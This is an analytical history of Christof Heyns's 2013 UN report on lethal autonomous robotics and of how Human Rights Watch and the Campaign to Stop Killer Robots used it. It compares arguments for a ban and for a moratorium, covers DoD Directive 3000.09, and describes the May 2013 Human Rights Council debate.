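# Christof Heyns's 2013 UN Report on Lethal Autonomous Robotics and the Response of Human Rights Watch

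## "Losing Humanity" and the preparation of the UN report, 2010 to April 2013

On 30 May 2013, at the UN Human Rights Council in Geneva, governments debated what to do about weapons that select and attack targets without a human decision each time. They were responding to a report by Christof Heyns, the Council's independent expert on unlawful killings. His *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) asked every state to suspend work on these weapons until governments agreed on a framework for them. Human Rights Watch, a non-governmental organisation based in New York, had gone further in November 2012, calling for a treaty to ban the weapons permanently before any army had one. It also coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that used Heyns's report to press governments that spring. In *Report on outreach on the UN report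 on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), the coalition's coordinator, Mary Wareham, described the debate as the first on the subject in any multilateral forum.

In November 2013, the 117 states parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts certain weapons, agreed to hold a meeting of experts on autonomous weapons, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*.

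Heyns and Human Rights Watch used different terms for much the same weapons. Heyns called them "lethal autonomous robotics", or LARs, while Human Rights Watch used "fully autonomous weapons" and, for the general public, "killer robots".

### The office and the law

The Human Rights Council consists of 47 states elected by the UN General Assembly. It appoints Special Rapporteurs, unpaid experts who each report on one subject and represent no government. A rapporteur can write to governments about individual cases, visit a country if its government agrees, issue press statements and present reports. States respond to those reports in speeches of a few minutes, in a session called an interactive dialogue. Neither the rapporteur's recommendations nor the Council's resolutions bind states, and states negotiate weapons treaties elsewhere. Governments can also decline to reply. Philip Alston (2010),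 in *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, recorded that Washington gave no substantive response to his study of targeted killings by the United States, Israel and Russia, and that the other two governments ignored it.

Heyns, a South African professor of human rights law at the University of Pretoria, succeeded Alston in 2010. The post covers killings in peace and in war, which is why a human rights expert wrote about weapons.

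International humanitarian law (IHL) governs conduct in armed conflict, while international human rights law (IHRL) protects individuals at all times and sets stricter limits on lethal force. Most of the argument about autonomous weapons concerns two IHL rules. Distinction requires attackers to tell civilians from lawful targets and to attack only the latter. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive relative to the anticipated military advantage. The Martens Clause, a looser provision dating from the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907, appeals to humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to conduct a weapons review, which determines whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use.

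### The case for a ban

Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, on 19 November 2012. Harvard Law School named Bonnie Docherty as its lead author. Others had already called for a prohibition. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an association of scientists and philosophers, proposed one at a meeting in Berlin in 2010, and the British group Article 36 called for a ban in April 2012. The political science blog Duck of Minerva listed these forerunners on the day of publication and judged Human Rights Watch the most influential non-governmental organisation to have joined them.

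*Losing Humanity* defines fully autonomous weapons by how much a human takes part. With a human "in the loop", the robot selects a target and fires only on a human command. With a human "on the loop", it selects and fires by itself while an operator watches and can override it. With the human "out of the loop", it does so without any human intervention. Human Rights Watch counted the last kind as fully autonomous, along with any on-the-loop weapon whose supervision is too limited to be meaningful, as when an operator has only a fraction of a second to object. No fully autonomous weapon existed in 2012, but some military and robotics experts expected one within 20 to 30 years. The report pointed to precursors already in service, such as defences that fire automatically at incoming munitions.

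On distinction, the central example is telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter. A soldier has to understand what the person intends, which "Losing Humanity" argued a robot could not do. Proportionality raises a similar difficulty, since weighing civilian harm against military advantage calls for subjective judgement in changing circumstances. Human Rights Watch considered two technical remedies that roboticists had proposed. These were algorithms that would process a combat situation quantitatively and "strong" artificial intelligence that would imitate human thought. It rejected both because the machine would still lack the human qualities the rules presuppose. This part of the case is the most open to challenge, because it makes a prediction about every future machine based largely on what robots of the time could not do.

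Supporters of autonomous weapons said that a robot would not kill civilians out of fear or anger. Human Rights Watch answered that emotion also restrains killing, because a person who identifies with another human being is more reluctant to harm that person. A dictator who orders troops to fire on a crowd risks that they will refuse or turn on him, and robots would remove that risk. Robots would also spare the lives of soldiers on the side that used them. "Losing Humanity" called this a laudable goal but warned that leaders who expected no casualties of their own might go to war more readily, and that civilians would then suffer more of the harm.

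"Losing Humanity" finally considered whom a court could punish if a robot chose its own target and committed what would be a war crime in a human. It argued that holding the commander, programmer or manufacturer liable would be difficult and arguably unfair, and that punishing the robot itself would make no sense. Without someone to punish, the law would neither deter future violations nor give victims justice. Unlike the argument about distinction, this one does not weaken as the technology improves, because a more capable robot's actions are, if anything, harder to trace to a human decision.

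Human Rights Watch and the clinic therefore asked all states to prohibit the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons, by treaty and in national law. They also asked for weapons reviews from the start of development and a professional code of conduct for roboticists. Steve Goose, who directed the organisation's arms division, argued in a press release from Human Rights Watch (2012) for acting before the weapons existed, because countries would be harder to persuade once they had invested in the technology.

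### Schmitt's objection

The most prominent legal reply came on 5 February 2013 from Michael Schmitt, chairman of the international law department at the US Naval War College, who wrote in a personal capacity. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) accused Human Rights Watch of conflating the law on weapons that are unlawful in themselves with the law on unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Biological weapons are unlawful in themselves, so using them is illegal even against enemy soldiers. A rifle remains a lawful weapon even if a soldier commits a crime by shooting a civilian with it. Schmitt thought some conceivable autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves, while others would be lawful weapons that could be used unlawfully, so lawyers should judge each system individually.

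He also argued that if fully autonomous weapons could not meet the legal standards, customary law already prohibited them, whether or not states signed a new treaty. He thought a ban was premature because no such weapon had gone beyond the design stage. In his view, prohibiting the whole class on speculation would mean giving up any future system that might harm fewer civilians than existing weapons.

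Schmitt has the stronger argument on the scope of the claim. A machine that attacks only tanks in an empty desert has little need to read a frightened civilian's intentions, so the argument from distinction does not apply to every fully autonomous weapon. But Human Rights Watch had not simply confused a weapon with its use. It had asserted that no weapon of this kind could ever comply with the law, which would make the weapons unlawful in themselves if it were true, so its disagreement with Schmitt is about the facts. States can also ban a weapon by treaty when existing law does not prohibit every use of it, as they did with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Schmitt's verdict that a ban was "insupportable as a matter of law" is therefore too strong.

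Human Rights Watch and the clinic did not address his objection two months later in Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013). They did doubt that testing could show in advance that a weapon would protect civilians in all circumstances, because no test range can reproduce a battlefield on which the enemy keeps adapting. If they were right, case-by-case reviewers would be approving systems whose behaviour they could not predict. On prematurity, Goose had already made his point about investment, which relies on a prediction about politics, whereas Schmitt's argument relies on one about technology. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, was still answering critics in the same journal twelve years later, and doubted that the two sides would ever agree.

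### Was Directive 3000.09 a moratorium?

On 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, US Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter signed Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012). The directive came too soon after the report to have been a result of it. It was the first public policy on autonomous weapons by any country.

The Directive works by sorting weapons according to their intended use. Under paragraph 4.c, three groups can go through the Pentagon's ordinary approval process:

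- semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that a human operator has selected, with lethal or non-lethal force;
- human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend manned bases or vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attack, provided they do not select humans as targets;
- autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment.

Anything else, including a robot that hunts and kills people on its own, falls under paragraph 4.d. Two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development and again before fielding. They must be satisfied with its testing, its safeguards against loss of control, and its legality. In cases of "urgent military operational need", they can ask the Deputy Secretary to waive all of these requirements except the legal review.

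Heyns called the Directive "a form of moratorium" and commended it. Human Rights Watch (2013) went further in a press release, describing it as in effect the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons. Neither label is accurate, because the Directive does not suspend any activity. A developer who wants to build a lethal autonomous weapon can begin after following a procedure and obtaining three signatures. Heyns's own summary, that the Pentagon banned such weapons "unless certain procedures are followed", describes a licensing rule.

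In the Directive, the three signatures are an approval, and the only waiver is for urgent need. Human Rights Watch read the paragraph on non-lethal force as a prohibition of lethal force, and the signatures as a waiver of that prohibition. The Directive would lapse on 21 November 2022 unless the Pentagon renewed it. This would have ended the requirement to ask senior officials first, but Human Rights Watch took it as the end of a temporary ban.

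The Pentagon's practice supported the label. Schmitt quoted talking points in which the department said it had no plans for lethal autonomous weapons beyond supervised systems for local defence. The department was therefore showing restraint in 2012, but only in its plans, which it could change without amending the Directive.

Other readers saw this at once. Within a week, Mark Gubrud wrote in *DoD Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), on ICRAC's website, that the policy looked at first glance like a "stony rejection" of a ban, with a presumption that the United States would go on to develop and use the weapons. His reading is closer to the text, although the sentence he quoted governs how commanders use approved systems and does not require them to acquire any. *DOD Directive on “Autonomy in Weapons Systems”* (2012), on the international law blog Opinio Juris, described the policy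 more plainly as a set of standards with mandatory review.

Human Rights Watch also wrote that the Pentagon had recognised a "basic requirement" for a human "in the loop" for decisions to use lethal force. Neither the policy paragraphs nor the enclosures contain that phrase. Paragraph 4.a requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Directive leaves open what level is appropriate. This cannot mean a human in the loop as *Losing Humanity* defines it, because paragraph 4.c allows supervised defensive weapons to select and engage targets without a human command. Duck of Minerva (2012) had questioned that November whether the wording was as clear-cut as the Pentagon wished it to seem. Later in the same review, Human Rights Watch itself asked whether one operator overseeing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would satisfy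 the policy, a question that would not arise if the policy required a human in the loop.

Human Rights Watch listed the shortcomings of the Pentagon's 2012 policy: the waiver, the vague wording, the expiry date, the possibility of exports and the omission of the Central Intelligence Agency, which ran its own drone strikes. But it wanted the policy to become the basis for a permanent ban, and Heyns hoped it would help win support for moratoria elsewhere, so both had reason to read it generously. The Pentagon's 2023 revision kept the 2012 definition of an autonomous weapon system and, in the view of Human Rights Watch (2023), had similar shortcomings.

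### The UN work before and after "Losing Humanity"

*Losing Humanity* quotes on its first page a sentence from Alston's last report to the General Assembly, dated 23 August 2010. Alston wrote that robotic weapons raised serious concerns "almost entirely unexamined by human rights or humanitarian actors". Heyns, newly in office, repeated the same words to the Assembly's human rights committee later that year, and The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, reported them as his own.

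Alston's report briefly raised many of the issues in the later debate. He wrote that the technology was spreading fast, with the United States going from fewer than 50 unmanned aircraft in 2000 to more than 6,000 in 2008. South Korea was testing a sentry gun on its northern border that, according to press accounts, could fire without a human command, although soldiers still made that decision. He asked who would be responsible if a robot killed civilians, and listed as possibilities the programmer, the officials who approved the program, the commander and the soldier who might have intervened. He noted that robots lack the sympathy and remorse that often restrain fighters, and that leaders might go to war more easily if machines did the fighting. He also doubted that humans could supervise the machines effectively, citing research in which operators' performance fell by half on average when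 they controlled even two unmanned aircraft at once.

Three of the main arguments in *Losing Humanity*, on accountability, emotion and the ease of going to war, had therefore appeared in a UN document two years earlier. Alston did not propose the same remedy, however, and called for neither a ban nor a moratorium. He also saw advantages in the technology, including fewer mistakes from fear or tiredness, and wanted governments to shape it to improve compliance with the law. He asked the Secretary-General to convene military officials, lawyers, philosophers and engineers to consider safety standards, testing before deployment, and recording systems that would let investigators reconstruct an attack. He left it to that group to consider whether states should ever allow fully automated lethal force.

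Heyns presented his report as a continuation of Alston's. He repeated and strengthened its request for an expert group and added a call for national moratoria. His preparations began before *Losing Humanity* appeared. In October 2012 New York University School of Law hosted an expert consultation for him, with background materials from Professor Sarah Knuckey and two of the school's human rights centres. Knuckey had also worked on Alston's report, so some of the expertise carried over from one rapporteur to the next. The European University Institute in Florence hosted a second consultation in February 2013, and in March Heyns spoke about LARs at a workshop in Birmingham. By then he had access to *Losing Humanity* and Schmitt's reply, and he cited both.

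Wareham wrote that Heyns consulted the campaign's members while preparing the report and that they provided input "on several occasions". This is the campaign's own account, and it does not specify what they contributed. In his acknowledgements, Heyns thanked four assistants and his hosts in New York and Florence but did not mention the campaign. Alston wrote first, Human Rights Watch built on his work and demanded a ban, and Heyns, whose inquiry was already under way, then had that demand to consider. The UN was therefore not simply responding to an alarm raised by Human Rights Watch.

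Heyns dated his report 9 April 2013. On 23 April, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots launched publicly in London. Human Rights Watch coordinated the coalition, whose members included Article 36 and ICRAC, both of which had called for a prohibition before Human Rights Watch did. The coalition asked for a pre-emptive ban on the development, production and use of fully autonomous weapons. Heyns's report appeared on the Human Rights Council's website three days after the launch.

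## What the Heyns report argued and recommended

Heyns's report has 22 pages and 126 numbered paragraphs, the last fourteen of which are recommendations. He describes it in paragraph 33 as "a call for pause". On most questions he gives the arguments both for and against the weapons, and on some he reaches no firm answer.

### Autonomy and supervision

Heyns defines a LAR as a robotic weapon that, once activated, can choose and attack targets without further human involvement (paragraph 38). He describes a robot as having sensors, a processor that "decides" how to respond to what they detect, and effectors that carry out the response. Robots vary in how much the processor decides without a person (paragraph 39). Remotely piloted drones, which have a human in the loop, are near one end of this continuum, and LARs are at the other. Even with LARs, people remain in the "wider loop" (paragraph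 40) because they programme the robot's goals and decide when to activate it.

Between the two ends are weapons that a human supervises and can override. Heyns doubted that the override would always give the supervisor real control, because robots often make decisions in nanoseconds and the supervisor may have no practical access to the information behind them. In such cases, he wrote in paragraph 41, the human is in fact out of the loop and the weapon is effectively a LAR. Human Rights Watch had counted such weapons as fully autonomous for the same reason. The problem can arise even when a person has to approve every target. Schwarz and Renic, two academics who oppose autonomous weapons, cite press reporting that users of Project Maven, an American targeting system, could approve as many as 80 targets in an hour.

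Heyns wrote that the Pentagon and Human Rights Watch both endorsed his definition, which overstates their agreement. The Pentagon's definition includes all supervised weapons, while Heyns's includes them only if the human override does not work. He also wrote in paragraph 45 that nobody had yet deployed robots with full lethal autonomy, and then listed Israel's Harpy, an "autonomous weapon system" that detects, attacks and destroys radar emitters. On a plain reading of paragraph 38, the Harpy was already a lethal autonomous robot. Perhaps Heyns meant only weapons that target people, but his definition is not limited to them.

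### War, law and policing

Heyns's first objection, in paragraphs 57 to 62, was that LARs would make states readier to use force. People do not want to die, to lose those they love or to kill, and this restrains governments. Sending robots weakens all of these restraints, and the public may come to leave war to officials as a financial or diplomatic matter. Supporters present unmanned systems as a cheaper alternative to a ground invasion. Heyns replied that a government without public support for an invasion might otherwise not fight at all, so total deaths could rise even if each war killed fewer people.

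Critics had said that the same logic would require states to give up smart bombs and high-altitude aircraft. Heyns answered in paragraph 60 that reducing the risk to one's own side differs in kind from removing it, because a war in which one side faces no danger is closer to "one-sided killing". But this answer also applies to remotely piloted drones, whose crews are already out of the line of fire. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, thought the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons was that they make it easier to go to war, but he saw this as an objection to modern warfare in general. He added that a ban would also make a state defending itself, such as Ukraine, risk soldiers whom machines could replace.

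Heyns was less pessimistic than Human Rights Watch about compliance with IHL (paragraphs 63 to 74). Supporters of the weapons wanted to measure them against human soldiers, which, he remarked, "is not always a very high standard". The roboticist Ronald Arkin had proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would keep a military robot within the law. Heyns wrote in paragraph 65 that if robots could comply better than soldiers, states might even be obliged to use them.

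The difficulties he described are practical. A robot might fail to see that a soldier is wounded or surrendering. In a counter-insurgency, an attacker often has to judge from people's conduct whether they are taking part in the fighting. Proportionality depends on the value of a target, which changes during a conflict, and lawyers interpret the rule through notions such as "common sense" that may not translate into a program. On the other hand, a soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is a fighter may shoot out of an instinct to survive, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon.

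Heyns concluded in paragraph 74 that LARs would sometimes meet the legal standards and sometimes fail them. A system set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply, while one that had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes might not. The first case is easy largely because a traditional battlefield has few civilians. In a city, the same system might return fire at a sniper in an occupied block of flats, and proportionality would again be a problem. Heyns asked whether the law could permit LARs in some situations and prohibit them in others, which is closer to Schmitt's case-by-case approach than to a ban.

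In paragraphs 75 to 81, Heyns considers who could be held responsible for an unlawful killing. Since a robot has no moral agency, he looks instead at programmers, those who build or sell the hardware, commanders, the subordinates who deploy the weapon, and political leaders. Commanders are liable for a subordinate's crime only if they knew or should have known of it, and they may not understand a LAR's programming well enough to meet that test. Manufacturers might owe damages under product liability law, but courts had hardly applied it to robots, and victims would have to sue from abroad, which they often could not afford. Heyns thought that if none of these people could suitably be held responsible, there would be a "responsibility vacuum" and the weapon should be considered unlawful.

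*Losing Humanity* had treated this gap as a reason for prohibition, but Heyns suggested ways to close it:

- assign responsibility before using the weapon, or split it among the candidates;
- install recording devices and review all footage after every lethal use, whoever died;
- amend the rules on command responsibility;
- rely more on the responsibility of states than on that of individuals.

Naming a commander in advance gives victims someone to blame, but punishing that commander for an attack nobody could foresee would still be unfair, as Human Rights Watch had argued. Recordings and state responsibility avoid this problem because neither requires a guilty individual. Heller points out that human armies have a similar accountability gap, since a soldier who fires on an ambulance, honestly believing it is an enemy tank, has committed no war crime. He argues that the gap counts against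 robots only if they would make such errors more often than soldiers do.

Heyns discussed the use of force outside armed conflict in only four paragraphs (82 to 85). Drones were already being used outside recognised battlefields, and he feared that states would use LARs against suspected terrorists in countries that were not at war. Governments could also use them at home to suppress demonstrations or terrorise the population. He expected LARs to have trouble meeting the stricter requirements of international human rights law, a subject central to his mandate, but he did not work through an example. Human Rights Watch (2024) later cited likely use in law enforcement as a reason why the weapons raise problems under human rights law.

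### Whether machines may decide to kill

The objections so far depend on what the weapons do and how states regulate them. In paragraphs 89 to 97 Heyns asked whether it is "inherently wrong to let autonomous machines decide who and when to kill". He supposed, for the sake of argument, that LARs complied with IHL and saved lives overall. The case against them then runs as follows:

1. Most legal and moral codes assume that a human being makes the decision to take a life (paragraph 89).
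2. Societies let machines observe, as when they call the lines at a sports event, but keep them away from value judgements with grave consequences, such as court verdicts (paragraph 91).
3. Whoever decides to kill should deliberate and take on the moral cost of each life lost, even in war (paragraph 94).
4. Machines have neither morality nor mortality, so they cannot do this (paragraph 94).
5. Leaving the decision to them would therefore create a vacuum of moral responsibility, even if the victim is an enemy fighter (paragraphs 92 and 93).
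6. If that is wrong in principle, no level of technical competence can justify deployment (paragraph 93).

The appeals to existing codes and to sport describe past practice, which does not show that the practice must continue. Heyns also cited a Hague Convention rule that combatants must "be commanded by a person", but an army's robot would have a human commander too. The argument depends mainly on the claim about moral burden. To support it, Heyns wrote in paragraph 96 that leaders who had made the central military decisions of the world wars went on to found the United Nations, and that nearly 70 years had passed without another global war. This is weak evidence, because those leaders decided how to wage wars, a decision that LARs would leave with humans, and the long peace has other possible causes, including nuclear deterrence. Heyns made a better point in paragraph 97, that a robot built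 to meet the minimum legal standard could never rise above it, while a soldier sometimes shows mercy that the law does not require.

Heyns left open whether machines should ever be allowed to decide to kill. He wrote in paragraph 94 that machines "should as a result not have life and death powers over humans". Yet in paragraph 109 he invited those who wish to deploy LARs to prove that specific uses should be allowed, and no proof could be enough if machines must never decide to kill. Heyns (2017) later resolved this tension by arguing that the rights to life and dignity rule out full autonomy in the use of force, even where human rights considerations might seem to favour it.

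### Heller's critique

Heller names Heyns repeatedly. He takes his definition of autonomous weapons from paragraph 38 of the 2013 report, but quotes the moral objection from a chapter Heyns published in 2016. Heller replies that a weapon makes no decisions but carries out targeting rules given to it by people who have decided to kill. Heyns had warned in paragraph 43 that a robot's autonomy is nothing like free will, but he also wrote in paragraph 28 that LARs would change "the identity of those who use" weapons. That wording is open to Heller's charge of treating machines as if they were human.

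Heller replies that LARs would not be the first weapons whose users may not know whom they will kill. The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, seeks any submarine within its range, and soldiers have long fired barrages into an area without choosing particular victims. He also doubts that compassion protects many civilians, because it does not prevent misidentification, which caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq according to an estimate he cites.

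In their reply, Schwarz and Renic name Heyns once, in a list of critics who, as they interpret them, hold that human life makes sense only in the context of human relations. They cite his writings of 2016 and 2017 but not the UN report. Their defence nevertheless fits paragraph 94. They argue that programming a weapon in advance is different from deciding in the moment to kill, and that a soldier who fires into an area still understands what killing a person means. They also consider the torpedo a poor comparison, because the systems that worry critics would choose among a much broader set of targets. Heller, whose rejoinder does not mention Heyns, asks why understanding what killing means should make war any less violent.

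Heller is right that paragraph 94, applied strictly, would condemn much ordinary warfare, since a gunner firing a barrage does not weigh each life. Heyns required only that a human "somewhere" make the decision, and a commander who launches a LAR might qualify. The difference Schwarz and Renic identify is real, but it is one of degree. An artillery officer chooses the place and time of an attack, while the operator of an autonomous weapon may leave both to the machine.

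But Heller wrongly counts Heyns among critics who would accept autonomous weapons that obeyed IHL as well as soldiers do. Paragraph 65 of the report mentions a possible duty to use such weapons, but paragraphs 92 and 93 put the question of principle ahead of any such benefit. In the 2016 passage Heller quotes, Heyns objects to machine killing "even if it may be more accurate than humans". Both men place the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the weapon.

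### The recommendations

In paragraph 113 Heyns asked the Council to urge every government to adopt a national moratorium. It would cover "at least the testing, production, assembly, transfer, acquisition, deployment and use" of these weapons and last until states had agreed on an international framework. In paragraph 118 he asked states directly to do the same, so a government could act without waiting for the Council. That paragraph mistakenly refers to the moratorium "described in paragraph 114" instead of 113.

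Heyns left research and development off the list, although he included them in paragraph 103 among the activities that weapons treaties typically restrict. He noted in paragraph 48 that the same robotic platforms can have civilian and military uses, and in paragraph 49 he called the freedom of scientific study "a powerful disincentive" to regulating research and development. The words "at least" allowed a state to go further. A halt to testing would also hamper development, since engineers could not try out the weapons they designed.

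The press release for the debate of 30 May, reproduced in Wittes (2013), *UN Special Rapporteur Calls for Moratorium on Lethal Autonomous Robots*, was less exact than paragraph 113 of the report. It announced a "global pause in the development and deployment" of the robots, but its list of activities omitted testing and the words "at least". The UN News headline, *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*, also went beyond paragraph 113, and The Hill's, *UN official calls for ban on ‘killer robots’*, described the pause as a ban.

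Heyns also asked the Council, in paragraph 114, to invite the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights to convene a High Level Panel of experts from fields such as law, robotics, military operations and philosophy. The panel was to publish a report within a year, assessing the technology and existing law and proposing a framework. The moratoria had no such deadline, so a state that adopted one would have to keep it for as long as other governments failed to agree.

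Heyns wanted states to be more open about their weapons reviews, which they carry out internally and whose results they need not disclose. He asked them to publish at least the procedure they follow, if not the outcome, and to be as open as possible about the measures they use to test robotic systems (paragraph 120). He also called for developers to adopt codes of conduct (paragraph 122), as Human Rights Watch had done.

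### Differences from "Losing Humanity"

Heyns cited *Losing Humanity* in five footnotes, using much of Human Rights Watch's analysis without adopting its conclusion that states should ban the weapons. Note 7 cites it as a source for that position and refers readers to Schmitt's reply. Note 14 cites it for the definition, note 44 for the difficulty of distinction in counter-insurgency, note 49 for the complexity of proportionality, and note 56 for the link between accountability and deterrence.

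| | *Losing Humanity* | Heyns |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with IHL | Impossible for fully autonomous weapons | Possible in some circumstances, especially alongside soldiers (paragraph 109) |
| Accountability | The gap supports a ban | States may be able to close the gap (paragraph 81) |
| Main request | A permanent ban, by treaty and in national law | National moratoria until states agree a framework (paragraph 113) |
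| Development | Part of the ban | Not on the list |

He also gave more space to the arguments for such weapons. Paragraph 31 presents both the call for a ban and the view of Arkin and two law professors, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, that these weapons could make war more humane. In paragraph 54, Heyns wrote that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic and that they "do not rape". They might also disarm or immobilise people whom soldiers would have killed.

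### The objection to a moratorium

Anderson and Waxman responded the following week in Lawfare's *Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They credited Heyns with presenting the other side better than most supporters of a ban, but thought a moratorium would share many of a ban's problems. They argued that it would be hard in practice to distinguish autonomous weapons from highly automated ones, that the states with the least investment in the technology would be the most likely to join, and that the most worrying actors might defect. They also opposed giving the UN's human rights office a leading role, because states developing the weapons would take standards from the existing law of armed conflict more seriously. They preferred national regulation combined with international discussion of best practice.

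Heyns had partly conceded the point about definition, writing in paragraph 48 that "bright lines are difficult to find". For example, a government that agreed to suspend the use of LARs could not tell from his report whether to stop using the Harpy. This is a serious fault because each state would interpret the suspension for itself, although the expert panel could have fixed it.

Heyns could offer only a hope that Washington's example would help persuade other states to join. His argument about timing was stronger. Governments able to build LARs said they had no plans to use them, but he recalled in paragraph 29 that states had once used aeroplanes and drones only for surveillance and ruled out using them for attacks. Paragraph 33 cites David Collingridge's 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* to describe a dilemma for regulators, who know little about a technology's risks before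 it exists and may be prevented by vested interests from controlling it afterwards. Heyns added in paragraph 34 that forecasts about LARs influence how much money goes into them, so predicting that armies will use them can make that use more likely.

These reasons for haste fit poorly with the scope of the moratorium. If investment makes later control harder, the early spending that matters most is on research and development, which paragraph 113 does not cover. A company could work on LARs for years without testing one and still acquire the interests that Heyns feared. Human Rights Watch's demand to prohibit development would cover this work, though it would be harder to enforce where the same research is also used for civilian robots.

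## How Human Rights Watch used the report and what states said in May 2013

Human Rights Watch began lobbying on Heyns's report a week before it went online. On 19 April 2013 in Geneva, it briefed more than 20 diplomats from 13 countries, including Brazil, Germany, India and Pakistan. The United States, the UK and France sent apologies for not attending, according to Wareham, who worked for Human Rights Watch and coordinated the campaign. Four days later, Human Rights Watch (2013) announced in a press release for the campaign's launch that Heyns would address the Human Rights Council in May and would probably recommend that governments act.

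### Letters, briefings and a synopsis

The report went online on 26 April, and the campaign published a statement welcoming it within a day. On 30 April it sent its members a template letter to foreign ministers. The letter asked each government to set out its policy on fully autonomous weapons, welcome Heyns's report and adopt a national moratorium. Members sent versions of it in at least 14 countries. Scoop's *Killer Robots Campaign and the UN Human Rights Council* (2013) records that the New Zealand members wrote to their minister on 23 May. Germany and the UK were among the governments that replied.

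Bloggers wrote about the report first. Newspapers followed after the Associated Press published a wire story on 2 May, *UN report wants moratorium on killer robots* (2013), which mentioned the campaign's approval. Wareham later listed 21 countries whose media had covered the report or the debate.

The campaign also condensed Heyns's 22 pages into a short synopsis, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013), dated 21 May. Much of it is faithful, including his point that robots would not kill out of revenge or panic. But it gives his reasons for thinking LARs would break international humanitarian law and omits his conclusion that they would sometimes comply. The campaign also wrote that Heyns had found new international law urgently necessary, although he had left it to an expert panel to assess existing law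 and propose a framework. Both changes made his position seem closer to Human Rights Watch's.

Campaigners asked governments to speak in the debate, to attend the campaign's event beforehand, and to work for a Council resolution that took up Heyns's recommendations. On the morning of 28 May, campaign representatives met officials of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs. Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch and Peter Asaro of ICRAC then briefed about 20 journalists. The New York Times reported that Goose told the journalists several governments might be willing to lead the drafting of a treaty, and that discussions with those governments had begun.

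That afternoon Goose and Asaro addressed about 60 people at the side event. According to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013), they argued that humans must control each strike. This test is stricter than the definition in *Losing Humanity*, which does not count a weapon as fully autonomous if a human supervises it effectively.

### A moratorium as a "first step"

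The campaign wanted a permanent ban, yet it asked states to adopt a moratorium that would end once they had agreed on a framework. It justified this in a press release of 28 May, Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *UN* (2013), by describing Heyns's recommendations as a first step towards a ban. The approach was also practical, because a government can suspend its own activities without negotiating with anyone, and a foreign ministry can endorse a request from a UN expert more easily than a demand from campaigners. The risk was that the eventual framework might permit some of the weapons, or that a government with a moratorium would say it had done enough.

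Two other organisations, the International Association of Democratic Lawyers and the Europe–Third World Centre (CETIM), rejected this approach. They told the Council that Heyns had not drawn the necessary conclusions from his own study. They called national moratoria "not a sufficient solution" and wanted states to outlaw the development, production and use of LARs in all circumstances. Human Rights Watch had asked for the same prohibition in *Losing Humanity*, so it disagreed with them only about whether to endorse a weaker measure in the meantime.

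On 14 May Wareham wrote to Eileen Donahoe, the US ambassador to the Council, on behalf of both Human Rights Watch and the campaign. In the letter, Human Rights Watch (2013) asked the United States to endorse the four recommendations that Heyns had addressed to states, on the grounds that they resembled what it was already committing to do. Besides the moratorium, these were to comply with international law at every stage of development, to be as open as possible about weapons reviews, and to take part in international discussion. Wareham also argued that the United States would benefit from a global prohibition, because American restraint would be hard to sustain if other countries deployed the weapons.

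The comparison was fair for most of the list but not for the moratorium. Directive 3000.09 allowed senior officials to approve lethal autonomous weapons, whereas Heyns wanted states to stop testing, producing and using them. One of the people who updated the Directive in 2023 later wrote in War on the Rocks that it does not regulate experimentation or prototyping. Engineers could therefore build and test prototypes that Heyns's moratorium would have forbidden.

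In its press release of 28 May, Human Rights Watch (2013) again described the Directive as in effect the world's first moratorium. The campaign's release of the same day did not use that label and stressed the policy's "ambiguities and loopholes". Wareham's letter had also mentioned the possible expiry and the waiver, so the accounts differed mainly in emphasis, and the government that the organisation hoped to persuade received the more favourable one.

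### What states said on 30 May

Heyns shared the session with the Special Rapporteur on internally displaced people, and he also presented his findings on killings in India, Turkey and elsewhere. Many of the delegations that spoke did not mention robots. On LARs, Heyns told the Council that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter" and asked for a "collective pause". He also said that the weapons might save lives on both sides in some circumstances, according to UN Geneva's official summary (2013).

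The fullest record of the debate comes from Wareham, an interested party. She and her assistants transcribed the statements on LARs from the UN's video, using the UN's English interpretation where necessary, and published them in July. The official summary is an independent check and mostly agrees with the transcripts, but it is much shorter and omits some positions, including all support for a moratorium. It also refers to "several delegations" that recommended a ban, although its entries attribute that recommendation only to Pakistan.

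Pakistan wanted states to "move beyond national moratoria" and consider a ban on the use of LARs. Its diplomat, Mariam Aftab, cited the 1995 CCW protocol prohibiting blinding laser weapons, which states adopted before any army had used such weapons. She argued that developing countries had suffered most from the wars since the Cold War and would suffer most from LARs. She said experience with drones showed that a technology is almost impossible to restrict once armies have it. Speaking separately for the 56 states of the Organization of the Islamic Conference, she only asked Heyns whether moratoria would be enough.

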